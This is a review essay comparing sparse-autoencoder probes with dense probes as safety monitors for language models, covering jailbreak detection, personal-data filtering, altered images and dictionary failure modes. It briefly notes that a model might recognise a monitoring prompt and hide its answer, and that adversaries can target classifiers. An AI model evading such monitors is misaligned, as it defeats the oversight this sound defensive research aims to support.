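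The shifted test set used prompts from other sources, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and two new innocent tasks (repeating a text in capitals and finding synonyms for its key words). The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted set 3,850. All probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best, although using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well.

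The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples from the same source, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team tried up to 50 features and two ways of choosing them, by difference of class means and by an L1 penalty, with similar results.

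The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a visible margin, and we can't tell from this experiment how the two compare on a shift that defeats dense probes. The results still count against the hypothesis of Smith and colleagues, who predicted that sparse probes would lose less accuracy than dense ones when the data changed. The sparse probes did well on familiar data but lost accuracy on the changed data, while the dense probe lost almost none.

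They suspected their dictionary was the problem, because it had been trained on ordinary text that included no real conversations. Fine-tuning it on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training a new dictionary on chat data alone did about as well as fine-tuning, and so did most other variations.

Another experiment removed the limit on the number of features. The team trained a linear probe on h', the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which contains all the information that the features together preserve. The table shows how much lower this probe scored than one trained on the original activations, presumably in AUROC.

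| Dictionary | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The SAE's reconstruction error therefore hardly matters on familiar data but matters more than ten times as much on shifted data. Someone who tested the SAE only on held-out examples from the training source would conclude that it had lost nothing important.

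Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned only imprecise versions of the right concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. Shortcuts may also have features as good as those for the true signal, in which case a small k would not favor the signal. They guess that several of these explanations apply together.

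### Is this a fair test of sparse features?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the post that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and does not really test SAEs. He thinks the arguments that they do generalize better were always rather weak, and that even a perfect dictionary might not have produced a better probe. He would consider a test fair if a person who understands the features chose which ones the probe may use.

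A DeepMind author replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a clear gap on this task suggests the SAE has not found the right concepts. He said a small loss would have bothered him less. According to the post, the team had also in effect already excluded some bad features, because it used SAE features to remove shortcuts from the data before training either kind of probe.

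Marks's objection is reasonable for auditing. The point of named features is that someone will read them and remove the bad ones, and automatically choosing the top 20 skips that step. But in making this objection, he concedes that sparsity alone can't be expected to make a monitor robust, so any gain would have to come from the person reviewing the features.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, built an artificial case in which the assumptions behind the hypothesis hold. They generated activations by mixing known concepts, with more concepts than coordinates and only a few active at once. The label depended on a single concept. They trained classifiers on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others.

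The paper's smallest example has three concepts. The training data pairs concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. A classifier for concept 1 can then do well in training by treating concept 3 as a sign that 1 is absent. This fails on the test data, which pairs 1 with 3.

When the researchers supplied the true dictionary and solved for a sparse set of active concepts separately for each input, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 concepts. A classical method that learned its own dictionary reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a dense probe, but it was less accurate than the dense probe when there were many more concepts. Ordinary SAEs had no consistent advantage over the dense probe at any size.

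So a good enough dictionary can make a classifier more robust, at least when the target is one of the dictionary's concepts. Whether harmful intent is such a target remains open, because the study tested real language models only on familiar data. No public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text.

Better training may narrow the gap. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that changing the training objective substantially improves SAE results on shifted data, but probes on the raw activations still do better.

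### Questions that a model can't answer

The shift in inputs barely affected DeepMind's dense probe. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose a harder target, whether a question can be answered from the information available. Unanswerable questions take very different forms. A passage may not mention the date the question asks for, an equation may contain an unknown variable, or a question may ask the age of a person who doesn't exist.

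They trained on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, and tested on four other datasets. Each sparse probe used one feature, read at the last token, from Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2. On SQuAD, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and the dense probe reached about 0.9.

On the other datasets, neither the sparse features nor the dense probe was reliable. At layer 31, both recognized unsolvable equations well. Some of the features chosen on SQuAD matched the dense probe on a dataset with similar questions, and some did fairly well on questions about celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. At layer 20, almost all the results were worse. The dense probe's accuracy on the new datasets varied widely across ten random samples of the training data.

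Heindrich and colleagues built sparse probes with up to five features. Accuracy on SQuAD rose with each added feature, but on the other datasets the larger probes did no better than the best single feature, and in some cases did worse. The extra features seem to have captured details of the training set, which makes a compromise between one feature and thousands look less promising.

More encouragingly, when the researchers in the same study searched each dataset separately, they found a single feature for each with an accuracy above 80%. The dictionary contained useful features for celebrities and equations, but training on SQuAD had not selected them. An auditor who knew what kinds of unanswerable question to expect could look for these features directly, but a monitor has to work on the kinds that nobody expected.

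The main results are also harder to interpret because they use each feature's value before its activation threshold, so a feature contributes even on texts where it would normally count as inactive. Its label describes the texts on which it is strongly active, and may not explain much about these lower values. Results with the threshold applied were similar overall, though fewer features were useful.

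### Other languages and formats

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), the earlier Anthropic report on biological weapons that helped raise hopes for SAE probes, also includes a test on changed inputs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues translated a synthetic set of harmful and harmless prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. On this set, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the dense classifier 0.90, a wider gap than on the original prompts.

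They illustrate the difference with a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia. When they rewrote it in misspelled shorthand, the dense classifier's output changed, but the SAE classifier still classified it as harmless.

It makes sense that features would help here. A feature for dangerous pathogens may respond to the idea in any language the model handles well, while a dense probe trained on English may also have learned how English prompts are worded. But the result does not show that a small named set would transfer, because the classifier was a logistic regression over the whole dictionary with an L1 penalty. The report also describes its findings as preliminary.

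The SAE classifier's advantage shrinks or disappears elsewhere in the report. On prompts written by people, the dense classifier was slightly ahead. The SAE classifier had also learned a shortcut, a feature for a style of formatting that was common in the harmless synthetic prompts. When the team removed this feature and retrained, performance fell on several synthetic sets, including the translated one, and stayed about the same on the human prompts. Some of the 0.96 therefore probably comes from this shortcut, which survives translation because only the language of the prompt changes.

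Bricken and colleagues built small decision trees that a person can read, which apply a sequence of yes-or-no tests to individual features. One simplified tree used three features, one for mentions of dangerous pathogens and two for practical steps in handling them. The trees were less accurate than the logistic regression, and the team recommends them only where ease of understanding matters more than performance. A determined adversary can target both dense and sparse classifiers.

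Tillman and Mossing (2025), researchers at OpenAI, later examined a similar change of language and found the opposite. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, they used a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labeled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. They trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. In a separate test, they moved between single messages and longer conversations. They tested each shift on two types of content, for four cases in total.

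The SAE probes took the maximum of each feature over all tokens and used the 1,000 features with the largest gaps between classes, out of a dictionary of about 512,000. In two of the four cases, they transferred worse than a plain dense probe on the last token. They did worse mainly when the language changed, while the methods performed more similarly in transfer between single messages and conversations.

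Tillman and Mossing plotted each probe's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, then compared how well probes did on shifted data at the same level of familiar-data accuracy. Their SAE probes beat the plain dense probe on familiar data for most tasks, so an SAE probe could do worse in this comparison and still be the more accurate monitor overall. The test sets were also small. The harassment set had 149 positive passages before the researchers split it by language or format.

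As in the earlier studies, taking maxima over tokens helped SAE probes but not dense ones. It hurt even the SAE probe on film reviews, where most of the evidence about sentiment was already at the last token. The study did not include attention probes, which had eliminated the SAEs' apparent lead in Kantamneni and colleagues' work.

The most robust method in the study was prompted probing, which uses a dense probe. The builder adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains the probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. The question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probing matched or beat the plain dense probe under shift in all four cases and needed less training data than the other probes. It takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the passage again. Tillman and Mossing also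 warn that a model might recognize the question as monitoring and hide the answer.

Other results suggest that features may not mean the same thing in every language. In one comparison by Gallifant and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, a classifier trained on SAE features of English texts had an F1 score of 0.710 on German texts, while a classifier trained on German scored 0.945. The eight datasets on which Kantamneni and colleagues found that dense probes performed better included three translated ones.

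### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the best-known success for SAE probes, a filter for personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the outcome, but the problem it describes is common. For privacy reasons, it could not train the probes on real customers' messages, so it used synthetic ones. The real messages the probes then had to work on varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal details.

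The probes read layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the main one. They classify each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Missing personal data was the worst error, so Goodfire prioritized recall. It tested the probes on synthetic messages like those in training, on a mixture that included messages adjusted to look more like real traffic, and on real messages in English and Japanese.

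SAE probes had higher recall than dense probes, and the gap was largest on the real messages. Attention probes came closer, but they too lost more than the SAE probes when the data changed. Goodfire says it tried several versions and many settings of the attention probes before reaching this conclusion. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs in a company's safeguards for a language model.

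This is good evidence that SAE features can hold up under a realistic shift, but it does not show that a small named set would. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it could draw on all 32,768 features in the dictionary. A person can't read such a forest as a list of reasons. Goodfire says it found the features very interpretable in its first investigations, but it does not report those results.

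The random forest may also have favored the SAE side. Decision trees split on one input at a time, which suits SAE features better than raw coordinates because each feature is supposed to represent something. Bricken and colleagues found that trees built on features beat trees built on raw activations. Rakuten's dense probe was built with XGBoost, which also uses trees, but Goodfire had tried logistic regression too and found XGBoost the best choice for the dense side. The attention probes don't rely on trees, so this bias can explain only part of the difference.

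A stronger competitor was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. It equaled the SAE probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and beat it when covering half was enough. Tillman and Mossing mention that a small fine-tuned moderation model at OpenAI also matched or slightly exceeded their best probes. Goodfire responds that a fine-tuned model needs more training, or a second model, to detect something new. Both sparse and dense probes can be added one at a time on the same activations with almost no extra computation.

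### Altered images

The clearest results in favor of SAEs come from images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which detects images subtly altered to make a vision-language model misdescribe them. SAEgis places SAEs inside one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and finds the 256 features whose activity rises most in altered images. It then raises an alarm when the number of these features that are active exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using only unaltered images, so that about 2% of them would cause an alarm.

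The dense method averages the activations of unaltered and altered images separately, then classifies a new image by which average its activations resemble more. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three kinds of attack, for the version of each method that combines three layers. NIPS17 and LLaVA are collections of everyday images.

| Data used to build the detector | Test data | Dense F1 | SAE F1 |
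|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the test | All three collections | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| NIPS17 | Medical images | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaVA | Medical images | 79.3 | 93.8 |
| Medical images | NIPS17 | 78.3 | 93.3 |
| Medical images | LLaVA | 74.7 | 95.2 |

The dense detector is slightly better on familiar images and in one of the four transfers, but far worse in the other three, almost entirely because of false alarms. In one of the transfers from medical images to LLaVA, the dense detector caught all 100 altered images but also flagged about 95 of the 100 unaltered ones. The SAE detector flagged about 10 of the unaltered images, still five times the intended rate.

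These errors may come only from a threshold that no longer fits the new images. F1 at a fixed threshold can't distinguish this from a real loss of information, and the paper gives no AUROC. Resetting the threshold might restore much of the dense detector's performance, and it would need only a sample of unaltered images of the new type, which an operator would often have. A trained linear probe would also have been a harder test than a comparison of averages.

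Even so, a detector whose threshold stays roughly valid is useful to an operator who doesn't know that the images have changed. SAE features might also help detect the change. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses directions from SAEs to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

SAEgis did not hold up under every shift. When the detectors used only the layer that passes image information to the language model, F1 fell by 41 points for the dense version and 36 for the SAE version on a new kind of attack. Combining three layers brought both back to their earlier level. In that test, the choice of layers mattered far more than the choice between dense and sparse.

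The detector is currently of little use as an auditable monitor. It needs at least 128 features for stable recall, and the paper examines which of them recur across datasets and attacks but does not identify what they respond to.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain their results, but one pattern stands out across them.

| Task and change in inputs | Features the SAE classifier could use | Result under the change |
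|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, new jailbreaks | 1 to 50 | Dense better |
| Unanswerable questions, new types | 1 to 5 | Both unreliable |
| Harassment and violence, new languages or formats | 1,000 | SAE transfers worse in 2 of 4 cases |
| Biological weapons, translated or encoded prompts | Whole dictionary | SAE better |
| Personal data, synthetic to real messages | 32,768 | SAE better |
| Altered images, new types of image | 256 in each of three layers | SAE better in 3 of 4 transfers |

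SAE features did better only where the classifier could use hundreds or thousands of them. Their advantage in those studies therefore can't come from having few features, which was the hypothesized protection against shortcuts. It may come from how an SAE represents activations, with most features at exactly zero and each one responding to a limited range of inputs. That could help someone building a monitor, but it would not help an auditor who wants a short list of reasons.

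Goodfire proposes four reasons why its result differs from most earlier ones. The first is the size of the shift, since synthetic and real messages may differ more than the datasets in other studies. This is plausible, and it fits the DeepMind case, where the dense probe's performance barely dropped. But nobody has measured the size of these shifts independently, and it would be circular to call a shift large because dense probes fail on it. The image results fit only partly, since moving to medical images hurt the dense detector badly when starting from one collection of everyday images but hardly at all when starting from the other.

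The second reason is that Goodfire classified single tokens, while most other studies classified whole texts. A token-level probe needs no pooling, so the max-pooling that explains some earlier SAE successes can't explain this one. The task may also suit a dictionary unusually well, because names and phone numbers are concrete and appear at particular places in a text, much like the fixed phrases that one feature can detect almost perfectly, whereas harmful intent depends on how the parts of a request fit together.

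Goodfire also points to its smaller dictionary, which has 8 features per activation coordinate, while earlier work mostly used 32. A larger dictionary tends to split one concept into several narrow features, and a probe trained on few examples may then find only some of them. Goodfire's own results cast some doubt on this, because its Japanese-only SAE had 32 features per coordinate and still beat the dense probe, though only on data like that used in training. A proper test would vary the dictionary size and keep the shift fixed, which none of these studies did.

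Language is the last of the four. On English-only data, Goodfire's SAE probes did not beat its dense ones, and Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support Japanese. But Goodfire trained both its probes and its dictionary on English and Japanese, which is a different problem from the one in Tillman and Mossing's study, where the probes had to carry over what they learned from English. Bricken and colleagues got better results after adding biology texts to their dictionary's training data, and DeepMind's probes improved after training on chat. A builder who expects the inputs to change would therefore do well to train the dictionary on a wide range of texts, including languages and formats that the labeled examples lack. These texts are much easier to collect because they need no labels.

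## Why do sparse features miss what a dense probe finds?

In most comparisons so far, classifiers limited to a few SAE features did worse than dense probes, while classifiers that could use a whole dictionary sometimes did better. A common explanation accounts for the worse results but not the better ones. According to this explanation, a probe on SAE features can only do worse because the SAE loses part of the activations, leaving the probe with less information.

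### Does an SAE probe have to be worse?

Every entry of z is a function of h, so z contains no information about a text that h lacks. The best possible classifier on h is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier on z.

The argument works best for a linear probe on the reconstruction h'. Since h = h' + e, any direction u gives

u · h = u · h' + u · e

and a probe that reads h' in place of h loses the last term. If e were pure noise, losing it would do no harm and might even help. But DeepMind's probe on h' did clearly worse on shifted data, so e must have carried something useful about harmful intent.

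However, builders mostly use a linear classifier on h rather than the best possible one, and SAE features aren't linear, because each is zero below some threshold. Suppose the activations had a single coordinate x, and a monitor should flag texts where x is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe has only one cutoff, so it must miss some of these texts or flag everything. The two features ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) solve the problem, because their sum is positive exactly when the monitor should flag the text.

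A probe on a whole dictionary is a neural network with thousands of hidden units, whose first layer was trained without labels. It can express functions that no linear dense probe can, which may partly explain why whole-dictionary classifiers did well on Rakuten's messages and on translated prompts. A dense probe with a hidden layer can learn such functions too, so it is the fairer comparison for a whole dictionary.

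A small set of named features gets little of this benefit. A probe that reads one feature at one token is a linear probe with a cutoff, and SAE training sets its direction without reference to the monitoring task. Using twenty features allows more flexibility, but this helps only if the dictionary contains the right concepts, preferably each represented by a single feature.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

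SAE training rewards a feature for how much of h it rebuilds, and a monitor may need something that makes up very little of h. As an invented example, let a token's activation be

h = 3a + 2b + 0.5u

where a, b and u are perpendicular directions of length 1, and u represents the user lying about who they are. A TopK autoencoder with K = 2 keeps a and b and drops u. It loses 0.25 of a total squared length of 13.25, or about 2%, and by the usual measure it is excellent. A dense probe that points along u can still separate this text from honest ones, but a probe on the features has nothing to go on.

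In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much structure the SAE error e has in real models by fitting a linear map that predicts e from the activation h. Using dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they found that the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, depending on the dictionary. The fit would have failed if e were random noise. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions, all of which a dense probe can read.

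Larger dictionaries recover some of this loss. But in the middle layers, with the number of active features per token held fixed, the part of e that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary may not help if a monitor misses something on those tokens.

The study did not test e for safety-related concepts. A builder could do this with little compute by training a linear probe on e alone. If that probe detects the target, the SAE has left out information that the monitor needs.

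### Concepts in pieces

Sometimes the dictionary contains the concept but divides it among several features. Goodfire associates this problem, called feature splitting, with large dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures it using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. The method trains sparse probes on one feature, then two, and so on, and counts a split whenever an added feature raises the F1 score by more than a set amount. Adding a second feature raised the score sharply for words beginning with L but hardly changed it for N. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, suggests that a letter might split because the model represents "is the letter L" as "is a capital L or a lowercase l".

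Feature splitting increases the number of features a monitor needs. If a monitor should cover five kinds of harm and each has split into six features, full coverage takes 30 features, which is too many for a small named set. Each feature can still have an accurate label, so an auditor who sees "rifles" and "explosives" on the list can ask which features cover other weapons.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here the dictionary has a general feature with a general label, but the feature is inactive on some of the texts that it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken over its job there. The training objective encourages this. In another invented example, let p be the direction for weapons and c the direction for nerve agents, again perpendicular and of length 1. A text about rifles has h = p and a text about nerve agents has h = p + c. A dictionary with one feature for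 p and one for c needs two active features to rebuild the second text. A different pair of features rebuilds both texts perfectly with only one active feature each:

| | Text about rifles, h = p | Text about nerve agents, h = p + c |
|---|---|---|
| "Weapons" feature: encoder p − c, decoder p | 1 | 0 |
| "Nerve agents" feature: encoder c, decoder p + c | 0 | 1 |
| Dense probe along p | 1 | 1 |

Since SAE training penalizes active features, it favors this second dictionary. A monitor that relies on the "weapons" feature will then flag rifles but miss nerve agents every time, a gap the dense probe does not have. An auditor who looks up the texts that activate the feature most will find rifles, tanks and bombs, which all fit the label.

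Training on labeled examples can fix the monitor by adding the "nerve agents" feature, but only if enough of the examples are about nerve agents for that feature to be selected. The monitor would still miss texts about a weapon that the builder did not think of. This may be why small sets of features do well on familiar data and worse on new kinds of input, although none of the studies of shifted data checked for it.

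*A is for Absorption* reports that absorption is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Builders therefore face a tradeoff, because a wider dictionary is also more likely to have features for specific dangers. The measurements cover only first letters, however, and the rates could be quite different for concepts like weapons.

### Concepts that the dictionary never learned

An SAE's dictionary can also have no feature for a concept. SAEs learn features for patterns that recur in their training text, and much of what a safety monitor is meant to detect is rare there.

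Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* how strongly a feature's frequency affects whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers it. They generated artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time. The most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 entries, enough for one per true feature. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common.

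This is a harsh test because 3,200 directions in 100 coordinates overlap heavily, and frequency was not the only problem. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none. Even so, an SAE gains little by representing something rare in its training data. A dense probe doesn't depend on how common its target is in ordinary text, because the builder supplies the examples.

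Missing concepts are the easiest of these failures to address. A builder can add texts on the relevant subjects to the dictionary's training data, as DeepMind and Bricken et al. did with some success, but must know in advance which subjects to add.

### Signals that resist a short list of names

SAEs are designed on the assumption that each concept is absent from most tokens. That assumption is wrong for a signal present on half of them, and representing such a signal incurs a large sparsity penalty. SAEs still learn some features that are active this often, and researchers long suspected that these features came from flaws in the training.

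In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether features active on more than 10% of tokens are artifacts of SAE training. They removed the directions of these features from a layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no frequently active features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE did learn frequently active ones. This implies that the model itself has signals that are active much of the time.

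Some of these signals have simple roles, such as tracking the position in a sentence or regulating how confident the model's next-word prediction is. Others have no fixed meaning that a label could capture. One pair of features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such features while the model wrote, then used a language model to classify which feature's example texts the result resembled more. Only 2% to 5% of cases were classified as unclear when the examples came from the same context, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts.

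Sun and colleagues think these features may mark whatever the current topic is, but they can't rule out a general meaning that people find hard to recognize. Either way, the dictionary contains the information, but it is hard to name. Someone who builds a monitor only from readable features has to leave such signals out, while a dense probe can use them.

Other targets are mixtures of many concepts. A short list can express a simple combination well. A sparse probe can flag texts that mention both a pathogen and a laboratory method by setting its threshold so that neither feature is enough alone. But suppose the target shows up only as 200 faint, independent clues, each with its own feature. If the average of each clue differs between positive and negative texts by 0.2 standard deviations, and the clues are normally distributed, the AUROC for k equally weighted clues is

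AUROC = Φ(0.2 √k / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Twenty clues give 0.74 and all 200 give 0.98. No feature in this example has a wrong label, and the dictionary lacks nothing. The probe does badly only because its list is short. Kantamneni and colleagues' results may partly have this cause, since small sets lost most on tasks such as recognizing paraphrases.

The people who label the data may also define a concept differently from how the model represents it. They might label a novelist's question about poison as harmless, while the model has a feature that responds the same way to any question about poison. A dense probe can adjust its direction to fit the labels, but a sparse probe must either accept the model's version of the concept or use some of its few features to correct it.

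### A test in which the true features are known

When a sparse probe fails on a real language model, it's hard to tell why. The dictionary may have missed the concept, or the model may not have a single concept of that kind. A dense probe's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because the probe could be combining many weak signals instead of detecting a single concept.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this ambiguity by using artificial activations. Its synthetic model has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features are common and some rare, and some tend to occur together. Most belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Because the researchers know which features are active in each sample, they can check an SAE against the truth.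 If an SAE fails here, the reason cannot be that the concept did not exist or was not linear.

Researchers trained five sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs with 4,096 features each. They matched every SAE feature to the true feature with the closest direction, then scored how well activity in one predicted activity in the other. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the same activations averaged 0.974 over the 4,096 most common true features. A linear classifier could therefore detect these features in the activations, but the SAEs recovered them imperfectly.

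Allowing more SAE features to be active at once caught more true cases but also raised more false alarms. Better reconstruction did not reliably mean better features. Matching Pursuit, the design that explained the most variance, had poor F1 scores because it used accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activations without learning the true features.

The comparison somewhat favors the logistic regression, which learned from labels. The SAEs learned their features without labels, and a feature counted as active whenever its value was above zero. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many entries as there were true features, which makes them more likely to blend related features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that dictionaries for real models are also smaller than the number of concepts.

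Chanin later used labelled examples from the same synthetic model to train sparse probes with k = 16, each detecting a single true feature that the dictionaries had room for. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE. The balanced classes made this test easier than the earlier one, but most of the information was evidently still in the dictionary, and labels helped the probes find it. An auditor, however, may get a list of 16 features where one accurately named feature should have been enough.

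The 0.88 is also out of date. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's creators set Anthropic's model Claude to work on the problem with little supervision. The F1 score rose to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, about level with logistic regression. One of the changes adds a second pass after the encoder computes the features. It subtracts their reconstruction from h, runs the encoder again on what is left, and uses the result to correct the activations.

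A well-designed SAE can nearly close the gap when its assumptions hold, but the post's author suspects that some of the gain comes from tuning to this one synthetic model. Results on real language models are mixed so far, and the self-correcting encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked best on synthetic data. The benchmark can mimic only the difficulties its creators thought of, and they had to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly those features are related.

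### Would a random dictionary do as well?

On real models, researchers have to judge a dictionary indirectly, for example by how accurately its best single feature predicts a known concept. To test whether such scores prove that an SAE has learned anything, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside restricted versions, in which some weights were fixed at random values or could move only a little from a random start. The best single feature had an accuracy of 0.72 in the ordinary SAEs and 0.69 in the restricted ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

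The restricted versions differ in how much they can learn. One has random decoder directions but a learned encoder. Because the encoder determines when a feature is active, this version's features can still respond to real concepts, so it isn't surprising that it matched the ordinary SAE in one comparison, at 0.70. A stricter version has random encoder directions and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. Its best feature reached 0.65.

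That is still well above guessing, and Korznikov and colleagues explain why convincingly. The dictionary has about 74,000 entries, and among so many random directions a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. The probe then uses labels to choose the best one. The random features in the earlier comparison on eight models did much worse, but they were not selected this way. A sparse probe's accuracy is thus weak evidence that the dictionary contains the concept.

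Training makes the features more readable. With random encoder directions, only about 30% of the features had labels that predicted their activity with an accuracy above 0.7, while the average accuracy for the ordinary SAE was 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered the concepts a model really has, a second training run should find them again. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features.

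The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A feature counted as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same feature in the reference. The table shows the share of features reproduced for two SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets its limit for a whole batch of tokens.

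| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The accuracy of the best single feature stayed close to the reference for every amount of training text. Judging by accuracy alone, a builder would conclude that 5 million tokens are enough. The dictionaries in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* were trained on about that much text, so the accuracies in that study may be sound even if training on more text would produce largely different features.

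A partial match can also be misleading. In one pair with moderately similar directions, the feature in the small dictionary responded to medical topics, while its counterpart in the reference dictionary responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Other work suggests that this instability is less serious for monitors. Ghosh and colleagues summarize a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change from run to run carry little predictive signal, and that they fall into groups that together cover the same part of the activation space in each run. If so, the features a monitor selects for their accuracy should be more stable than average. A builder can check this by training several dictionaries and comparing the short-listed labels.

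### Better dictionaries, and doubts about the scores

The most developed answer to absorption is the Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the features and requires several opening segments of the list, for instance the first 128, the first 512 and so on, to rebuild the activations without help from the rest. Leaving out the sparsity terms, the loss is

L = Σ_m ‖h − h'_m‖²

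where h'_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. In the example with weapons, suppose that the general feature is in the first segment and the nerve-agent feature comes later. The first segment must then do its best with h = p + c on its own, so the weapons feature has to be active. General features can no longer leave their work to specific ones.

Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, gives some evidence that this works. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew in all the earlier designs it covers, but generally held steady or improved in Matryoshka SAEs. Their reconstruction is less complete, however, as it also was on the synthetic benchmark. This could be a good trade for a monitor that uses a small set of named features, since it ignores most of the reconstruction anyway, but a worse one for a probe on the whole dictionary.

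Claims of this kind depend on the reliability of the tests behind them. Chanin audited six of the suite's tests and found that two failed badly. Chanin repeated the tests with different random seeds, tracked their scores during training, and applied those that allow it to synthetic SAEs of known quality.

One of the two failing tests is directly relevant to auditing because it is nearly the same as correcting a monitor by hand. It trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, for example with only male doctors, then switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. But a perfect synthetic dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained ones, and the scores of two of four SAEs for a real model fell during training. Good results on the test are therefore poor evidence that named features make shortcuts easy to remove. The other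 test measures whether switching off the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected, and its scores also fell with training in some settings.

The most reliable test was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. At k = 5, two single runs had to differ by only 0.008 in accuracy for the difference to be trustworthy. The suite's original probing test, which uses five datasets, required a difference of 0.035 at k = 1. Ordinary and partly random SAEs differed by 0.03, so a single run of that test could not reliably distinguish them.

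Close variants of one design were hard to tell apart, even with the best test. When Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each, on several of the tests the version that scored best was different for each starting point. A builder choosing a dictionary for a monitor would do better to train several copies of each candidate and compare them on labeled examples of the monitor's own task, including some that differ from the training data.

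## Does a feature's name tell an auditor what the monitor responds to?

An auditor has to read a feature's name to interpret an alarm, while a builder can choose a dictionary by testing it on labeled examples without reading the names. A name such as "getting around a safeguard" is usually one language model's guess about what a feature inside another model responds to.

### How a label is made and scored

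The usual method for labeling features and scoring the labels comes from 2023 research at OpenAI on explaining single neurons. A language model writes a label based on the texts that activate a feature most. Another language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

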